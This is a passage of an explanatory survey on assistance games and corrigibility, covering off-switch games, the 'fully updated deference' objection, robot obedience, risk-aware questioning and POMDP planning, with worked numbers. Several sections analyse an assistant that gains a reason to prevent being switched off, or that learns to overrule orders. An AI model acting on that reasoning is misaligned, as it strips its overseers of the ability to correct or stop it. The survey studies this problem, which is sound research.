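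An assistant can also have good reason not to wait for a person, even one who never makes mistakes, if it knows something that person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of running version and suitable version are equally likely.

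| User's system | Value of running code for version 1.0 | Value of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. The old code can do little harm, and when the assistant asks only about the new code, the user has a better idea of what they are approving.

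Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information or the assistant less can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. Letting the two communicate doesn't reliably help, unless one of them can tell the other everything it knows.

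### The problem of fully updated deference

The assistant defers only while it has something to learn from being stopped. If Alice never errs, proposing the hotel gains 8 when Rob is 60 percent sure that she wants it, but 0.5 when Rob is 90 percent sure. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, uses this point to argue against relying on an assistant's uncertainty to keep it under control.

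In Arbital's example, an AI considers three possible utility functions and has begun to act on the first. It sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong. If the other two call for very different outcomes, letting the humans take over may be better than compromising between the two, because the humans will pursue whatever is right. But the AI can also avoid being shut down, learn more about what the humans want, and then act on that.

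In the four-action example, suppose that if the assistant is switched off, the person does the job alone and gets 80 percent of the best reward under each candidate, or 6.64 on average. If the assistant's only alternative is to take B for 5.15, it accepts being switched off. If it could stay on, learn the true reward function at no cost and then act, it would expect 8.3, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

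Once the assistant can learn nothing more, it maximises its mean reward function, in line with Theorem 3, and treats that function as fixed. Uncertainty therefore delays the assistant's independence but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be short, because an assistant that foresees what it will do after learning can protect that plan from the start.

If the true reward function is among the candidates, this may be no loss to the person, who also prefers 8.3 to 6.64. The danger arises when it is not among them. Suppose the person dislikes all four actions and reaches for the switch while the assistant is doing A. None of the three candidates represents this preference, so the assistant takes the gesture as evidence against R1 and moves on to D.

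Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the objection, which Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised. Russell replies that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero, and that a designer can avoid this with a broad prior. Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to become certain, because it stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects the mean reward function at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently state.

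Russell also argues that a near miss would be acceptable, because if the AI's final goal differed from the true one by 0.1 percent, people might still get 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. That is right if the error only slightly reduces what people get. But Skalse and Abate found that a mild error in the behavioural model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, so an AI with a nearly correct learning rule could still end up with a goal far from the true one.

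His third reply is that staying on to observe is an action that people may object to. An AI that isn't sure they would allow it should ask about that too, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. In the four-action example, the assistant would accept being switched off if staying on harmed the person by more than 1.66. This reply works only if the assistant recognises the harm, so it again depends on having the right candidates.

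Both sides accept that a good enough learning rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave to act alone. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI still wouldn't let anyone correct a mistake in the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Uncertainty doesn't protect against this, but it remains useful while the AI is still learning and its model is roughly right.

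Benavoli and colleagues suggest handling shutdown separately from uncertainty. In their proposal, an instruction to shut down has absolute priority, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The assistant therefore does not calculate whether it could do better by staying on.

### Obedience and the choice of estimate

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round, so it never has to decide whether to ask. The robot infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far, then either obeys or does what it thinks is better. A robot that acts on the posterior mean has the highest expected reward. It obeys every order only if the person never errs. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are actually best.

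The maximum likelihood estimate has an advantage here. A robot that uses it obeys the first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best choice, while a robot that uses the mean or the MAP estimate may overrule the order because of its prior. Assuming the wrong β only rescales the maximum likelihood estimate and so doesn't change the robot's actions, but it can change the actions of a robot that uses the mean.

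Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features. A robot with irrelevant features added to its list obeyed more than it would have with the right list, and it still earned more than one that followed every order. When features were missing, the robot obeyed too little and could earn less than one that followed every order.

They use the best fit's obedience to detect this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have recommended the same action. If the list of features is complete, the recommendation should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, some features are probably missing, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as much when none were. This partly answers the worry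 about missing candidates, at least in a setting this simple.

### Choosing what to ask

When many questions are possible, the assistant needs a way to pick one. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a point estimate with the whole posterior:

1. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the MAP estimate.
2. For each possible starting state, it computes the MAP policy's value at risk, a high percentile of its regret such as the 95th.
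3. It asks the person what to do in the state where that figure is largest.
4. It adds the answer to the evidence and repeats the process until the largest figure is below a chosen limit.

In the four-action example, the MAP policy takes action A, which has a 95th-percentile regret of 18. If the limit on that regret were 5, the robot would ask before acting. It would still use the point estimate to choose its action, but it would use the posterior to decide when it had learned enough to act.

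An older method, Active Sampling, queries the human where the posterior is most uncertain about the best action. Brown and colleagues compare it with the risk-based method on a small map where every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue square. Active Sampling keeps querying that edge. The risk-based method queries it once and then moves on to a square next to a yellow one, because a loss that no policy can avoid adds nothing to regret. The risk-based method also reduced the loss faster on maps of 64 squares with 48 features.

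They tested a second kind of question, in which the robot shows a short trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts. The robot learned more from each question with a method called ARC, which chooses the trajectory expected to provide the most information. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method. Few people would wait 14 minutes between questions, so the risk-based method is the practical choice.

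A high-risk state isn't always the best one to ask about, because the method measures how badly the current policy might do there and doesn't calculate how much an answer would help. If the person is likely to be wrong about that state, a question about a less risky one may help more.

An assistant can also choose which action to propose. Suppose the person gets C unless they accept the proposal, and they always choose correctly. Proposing A gives an expected reward of 6.4, because the person accepts it under R1 and falls back on C otherwise. Proposing B or D gives 5.9. So A is the best action to suggest, even though it is a terrible one to take without asking. If the person chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, the expected reward is 5.3 for proposing A and 5.6 for proposing B, so B is the better suggestion.

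Benavoli and colleagues describe both of these rules and a third, which they call "corporate", that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. Here that is B, with a probability of 0.75 if the person never errs. The name reflects that, over repeated interactions, this rule leads to many messages, from which companies that charge by use profit.

### Acting on one random draw

Sometimes an assistant can learn only by acting and seeing how the person reacts. Posterior sampling handles this by drawing one reward function from the posterior, acting as if it were true, updating on the result and drawing again. It tries more probable candidates more often and stops trying candidates once the evidence rules them out.

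Suppose B is unavailable in the four-action example and the assistant faces the same choice repeatedly, learning the reward after each action. If it acts on the mean, it chooses C. Because C is worth 4 under every candidate, the assistant learns nothing from the reward and keeps choosing C. If it uses posterior sampling, it starts with A 40 percent of the time and D 60 percent, for an expected first-round reward of −0.62. The reward from either action reveals whether R1 is true, so from the second round on the assistant picks the best action and averages 8.3 per round. Its expected total over three rounds is 15.98, compared with 12 from always choosing C.

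If B is available, posterior sampling is the worse method. The mean then selects B, which earns 5.15 in the first round and identifies the true candidate just as well. Posterior sampling never selects B, because no candidate ranks it first. It also ignores how bad an experiment could be, and if no feedback arrives, it keeps earning −0.62 every round.

The method is popular partly because each round needs only one draw and one planning problem. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends it to learning from human preferences. One algorithm, warmPref-PS, starts from an existing set of comparisons and models each rater's competence, so that unreliable raters have less influence on the posterior. It then learns from its own choices, with significantly lower regret. Another algorithm, PSPL, draws a reward model and transition probabilities together. Agnihotri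 proves a bound on its simple regret, which is the expected shortfall of the policy it finally recommends.

### Planning with the reward as a hidden state

The most complete approach treats the true reward function as a hidden part of the world's state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The assistant plans over its own beliefs. For each possible action, it considers what it might observe, how its posterior would change and what it would do next. Asking a question is one of these actions. If asking takes one step and γ is 0.9, a perfect answer in the four-action example is worth 0.9 × 8.3 = 7.47 before subtracting any penalty for asking, so the assistant asks if that penalty is less than 2.32.

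Planning several steps ahead can reveal value that a one-step calculation misses. If the person is wrong about R1 25 percent of the time, one question is worth nothing, because neither answer would move the assistant away from B. An assistant that values only the next question would therefore never ask it. Two questions together are worth 0.83 if the errors are independent, because two answers of "yes" would justify A and two of "no" would justify D.

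The difficulty is the amount of computation. With ten possible actions and five possible observations at each step, a plan ten steps long has about 10¹⁷ branches, and each branch needs its own posterior. Milli and colleagues define their problem as a POMDP of this kind but analyse only a version in which the rounds don't affect each other, so the robot never has to look ahead.

A designer can save work by keeping a full distribution only over what the assistant might still learn. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, do this for an agent that learns from experts who know more than it does. In one of their examples, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and another hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. An agent that copies how often the expert opens each door chooses at random,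 for an average reward of −45 before discounting. An agent that first listens for the tiger, which has a reward of −1, can find the gold every time if its hearing is perfect.

Their method infers a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations and then averages it, because the agent will never observe a reward and so can't learn more about it. The plan keeps the tiger's position uncertain, because the agent can learn it by listening. But the expert never listens, so the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty for listening is, and the designer has to supply that as a prior. The commuter's assistant lacks the same kind of evidence. People who know their own preferences never need to ask about them, so their journeys don't show how much they would mind being asked.
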